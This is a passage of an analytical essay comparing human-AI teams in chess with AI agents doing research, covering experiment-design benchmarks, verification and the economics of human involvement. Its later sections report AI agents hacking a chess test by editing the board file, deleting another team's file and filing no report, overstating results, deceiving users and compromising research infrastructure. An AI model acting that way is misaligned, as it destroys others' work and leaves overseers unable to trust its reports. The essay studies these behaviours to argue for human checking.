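The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on each, but with only 43 projects those leads could be due to chance. So the AI's ideas were worse than they had looked on paper, though not clearly worse than the experts' ideas. The researchers had to change some experiments, and in six AI projects they replaced human evaluation with automatic evaluation. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that such changes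 explained only a small part of the drop.

The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations old by late 2026. Another finding will probably stay relevant longer. The scores that expert reviewers gave ideas beforehand mostly correlated only weakly with the scores after the work was done. If experts can't tell from a proposal how it will turn out, human taste in questions may be a smaller advantage than researchers like to think.

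Kanke tested newer models in October 2026. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, once as a single agent and once as a team of agents, and proposed five small experiments for each paper. They predicted the outcomes and ranked their proposals. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones.

The AI models that judged the results rated 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. Only about 5% opened a new direction, and 44% matched an experiment on lists of obvious next steps that the models had drawn up from the papers alone. For one paper, the four larger models all began their lists with the same check, both as single agents and as teams.

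The agents weren't especially good at choosing among their own ideas. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable of its five more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than the one the agent had written down first. No people proposed experiments in this test, so a researcher might have done no better. The ranking mattered little here because each experiment took at most 45 minutes on one processor, so anyone could run all five, but it would matter a lot for a training run that takes months.

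AI has made more progress on problems that somebody else has chosen. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 experts at designing experiments for eight problems in AI development. The experts and models only described their experiments, and the same AI agent coded and ran them all. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one processor. If the best expert needed 20 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model got a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

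Jaffe and Sherburn didn't let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, so they didn't measure how well a human-AI team would have done. The result may mark the start of a centaur period for this kind of work.

They also looked for submissions with a component that didn't exist in published research. None of the 540 AI submissions they examined had one, and the experts hadn't produced any either. This test therefore gives no evidence that original ideas are a lasting human strength, though they may well be.

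An agent would choose better if it could predict the results of experiments. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) notes that in earlier studies, models picked the better of two ideas more often than chance. Jaffe and Sherburn set a harder task, predicting the exact scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models had closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the current trend continues, they would close 90% of the gap in October 2030. So for some years, agents will probably have to run many experiments to find out what works, as people do.

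### Checking the answer

A finished chess game has a result that nobody disputes. So does a computer-checked proof, because the program either accepts every step or doesn't. Many other research claims take far longer to test. Si and colleagues needed about 4,400 hours of expert work and 160 hours of reviewing to find out how good 43 ideas were. Stockfish's developers, by contrast, can test a change to their engine in tens of thousands of games.

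People should do relatively better when results are slow to check, because agents do best when they have a quick and reliable score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring for four of their problems from the agents, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the experts always had the score, so they might have lost just as much without it.

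URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report, describes a similar weakness. On tasks that agents couldn't solve by gradually raising a score, they made critical errors, did easier versions of the tasks and overstated what they had achieved.

Agents also made the basic mistake of not measuring how much results varied between identical runs. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. The best experts measured this variation first and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it.

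Suppose chance alone shifts a score by about half a point (one standard deviation), and an agent tries 20 changes that all do nothing. The best of the 20 will typically seem to gain about 0.9 points. An agent that believes this result will build its next experiments on a change that doesn't work.

A person who insisted on a second run would help, but a developer could also write that rule into the agent's instructions. Slow checking also makes it harder for people to develop reliable intuition, which takes plenty of feedback. A researcher who has to wait a year to find out whether a hunch was right doesn't get much. Without a clear score, AI alone may take longer to match a human-AI team, but it will also be harder to tell when it has.

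### What a small improvement is worth

When 90% of chess games are draws, the better side can lead by at most 35 Elo points, however good its ideas are. Research has no such limit. Suppose a company spends $100 million on computing for experiments, and its researchers' advice makes that computing 3% more productive. The advice is worth $3 million, enough to pay about 12 people for a year at $119 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn used to calculate their experts' costs.

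People are much less likely to be worth their cost on small experiments than on large training runs. An expert's attempt in the study cost $9,123 on average, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. A 3% saving would cover the difference of about $8,800 only if it applied to about $295,000 of computing, and the full 40 hours of computing allowed for each attempt cost only about $100.

The lack of a ceiling also makes human mistakes more harmful. In 2017, a centaur who wrongly rejected the engine's move usually drew anyway. If a researcher talks a company out of a good direction, the company may lose everything it would have gained from it. That loss can easily outweigh several 3% improvements.

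It would also be hard to tell which researchers were helping. The best model attempted seven of the problems six times each, and the confidence interval for its multiplier still ran from 1.15 to 4.37. A measurement that imprecise could hardly distinguish a person who made the work 3% better from one who made it 3% worse.

### Strong at some tasks and weak at others

Engines had weak spots, such as closed positions and fortresses, but by 2017 they were stronger than people in almost every kind of position. AI agents' abilities are much more uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded about three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing code to serve models. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, a model's multiplier often differed by orders of magnitude from one problem to another, and two leading models refused to work on one of the eight problems.

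Research tasks also depend on one another. OpenAI noted in September that a failure at any stage can hold up the whole process. Take a project with five steps, all of which must succeed. If AI succeeds 95% of the time on four of them and 25% of the time on the fifth, it completes the project unaided in

0.95⁴ × 0.25 = 20%

of attempts. If a person takes over the weak step and succeeds 90% of the time, the figure rises to 73%. The person does only one step in five, but the team is more than three times as likely to finish. Improving the AI on the other four steps would barely change this.

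However, models may improve at the steps they now do poorly. At the end of 2025, they were still weak at designing experiments. The multiplier of leading models had been doubling every 14 months, but from December 2025 it doubled about every three months, or roughly a tenfold gain in ten months. Anyone who had chosen experiment design as the human part of the job would have had less than a year before the best model overtook the experts in this test.

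The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months relative to the best expert's. The models mostly got faster at reaching a good result, which helps less when a company needs a better result than any expert can produce.

### Sharing out the tasks

A chess team makes one move at a time, so if the person chooses it, the engine's choice goes unused. A research group has many tasks open at once. People can add to the group's output even if AI is better at every task, by taking the tasks where they are least far behind and leaving the rest to AI. Economists call this comparative advantage.

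Suppose an agent is twice as fast as a person at reviewing results and 20 times as fast at writing code. A person who reviews results for eight hours saves the agent four hours. In that time, the agent can write as much code as the person could in 80 hours, or two working weeks. The person therefore adds to the team's output despite being slower at both jobs.

This only works if the agent's time is scarce. In one of Anthropic's alignment experiments, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. If a company can start another agent at that price, the agent's four hours are worth $16, while the person's day costs $1,200. An hour of the agent's time would have to be worth $300 to cover that cost.

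Computing power limits AI research now, and OpenAI expects that it may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. But agent labour is growing quickly. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work.

### When people slow the work down

Comparative advantage also assumes that the agents don't have to wait for the people. Suppose a team takes ten days to produce a result worth 1.2, and AI alone takes one day to produce a result worth 1.0. The team's result is 20% better, but the team produces 0.12 per day, while AI alone produces 1.0, or about eight times as much.

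In research, the centaur period could end long before human advice became useless. A result that is 20% better justifies at most 20% more time, so on a one-day project people would have to do their part in about five hours. If they took longer, a company that wanted as much research as possible would stop waiting for them, even though they improved every result they worked on. This couldn't have happened in chess, where both sides had the same clock and gained little by finishing early.

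Sometimes only the best result counts, as when a company needs one recipe for training its next large model. In ten days, the team might produce one recipe worth 1.2, while AI alone could produce ten worth 1.0 on average. If the values of those ten typically vary by about 0.2, the best should be worth about 1.3. AI alone would still win, provided it could tell which one was best. If checking is unreliable, the team's single good result may be the safer choice.

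Long experiments change the comparison much more. Suppose every project also needs an experiment that takes w days, whoever designed it. The team then produces 1.2 / (10 + w) per day, and AI alone produces 1 / (1 + w).

| Length of the experiment | Team's output per day | AI's output per day | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 1.000 | AI, 8.3 times |
| 10 days | 0.060 | 0.091 | AI, 1.5 times |
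| 30 days | 0.030 | 0.032 | AI, by 8% |
| 44 days | 0.022 | 0.022 | Even |
| 90 days | 0.012 | 0.011 | Team, by 9% |

A 30-day experiment removes nearly all of the team's disadvantage, and after 44 days the team is ahead.

A shortage of computing power has a similar effect. If a company can run only one project every ten days, an AI that plans its project in a day then has to wait nine days. The AI alone and the human-AI team each produce one result every ten days, and the team's result is 20% better. A company with enough researchers could also have several teams planning at once to keep its computers busy.

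When computing limits the pace of research, the most valuable skill is getting more out of each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this skill, and their best model already outperformed the experts. The team's 20% is an assumption. A similar test in which experts could see and change the model's plans would show whether they can still improve on its choices.

### Agents that cheat

A chess engine can improve its result only by finding better moves. An AI agent with access to a computer has other options, including cheating. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game, but it hacked the test in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board.

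That model is now old, and the newest ones vary widely. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example from the test. An agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

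| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so cheating is not an inevitable result of capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to CyberScoop, more capable models didn't cheat more often, and the researchers thought training methods were to blame. Models also didn't acknowledge that they were cheating, and when users challenged them, fewer than half said it was wrong.

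A company can't use these rates to predict how often its own agents will cheat, because cheating depends heavily on the task and the instructions. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of the leading models, which they attributed partly to careful prompts and task design. URIBurner cites a much higher rate from METR's report, in which at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. At that rate, if agents appeared to succeed in 50 of 100 such runs, at least eight of those successes would involve cheating, and the true success rate would be at most 42%.

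Cheating and other unwanted behaviour also happen outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and in 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

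### Keeping people to check the work

A company might therefore keep people as checkers even after their help stops raising the score. Suppose agents deliver 100 results that all look successful. Each honest result adds 1 point, and each fraudulent one that gets through subtracts 5, because colleagues waste time building on it. A human checker catches 60% of the fraudulent results but also wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. The point values and the checker's accuracy are invented, but the three cheating rates come from Gray Swan's test.

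| Cheating rate | Apparent successes without checks | Apparent successes with checks | Real value without checks | Real value with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 100 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 92.6 |
| 8.0% | 100 | 90.6 | 52.0 | 71.4 |
| 62.8% | 100 | 60.5 | −276.8 | −90.3 |

The checker adds a great deal at a cheating rate of 8%, but at 62.8% the company would do better not to use the agent at all. The checker lowers the number of apparent successes in every row, so anyone who counted only those would conclude that people had become a handicap.

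When agents cheat on 0.8% of tasks, the checker does slightly more harm than good, for the same reason that overrides stopped helping strong engines. With these numbers, checking helps only when agents cheat on more than about 1.6% of tasks. If a fraudulent result did 50 units of harm instead of 5, as it might if it concerned the safety of a widely used model, checking would help at any rate above about 0.2%.

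People may also struggle to check all the work that agents produce. A researcher at OpenAI who was responsible for an average share of the agents' work in August would have had about 25 hours of it to check each day. Two hours of checking would allow less than five minutes for each hour of agent work. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and proposes planting opportunities to cheat so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine every run and people confirm the cases it flagged, which takes much less human time but misses whatever the auditor overlooks.

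If AI also becomes better than people at checking work, companies and governments may still want a person to answer for important decisions. OpenAI, where people still make such decisions, said in September that any move towards AI that improves itself must depend on preserving human control. Accountability is a reason to keep people involved even if they make the research slower and no better. They need the time and authority to refuse, because the accountability of a person who approves everything is only formal.

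The PAL organisers banned automatic play, so they could not compare human-computer teams with unaided engines. Similarly, a company that requires human approval for all its research could not compare supervised agents with unsupervised ones, unless it also let some agents finish low-risk projects alone and checked the results afterwards.
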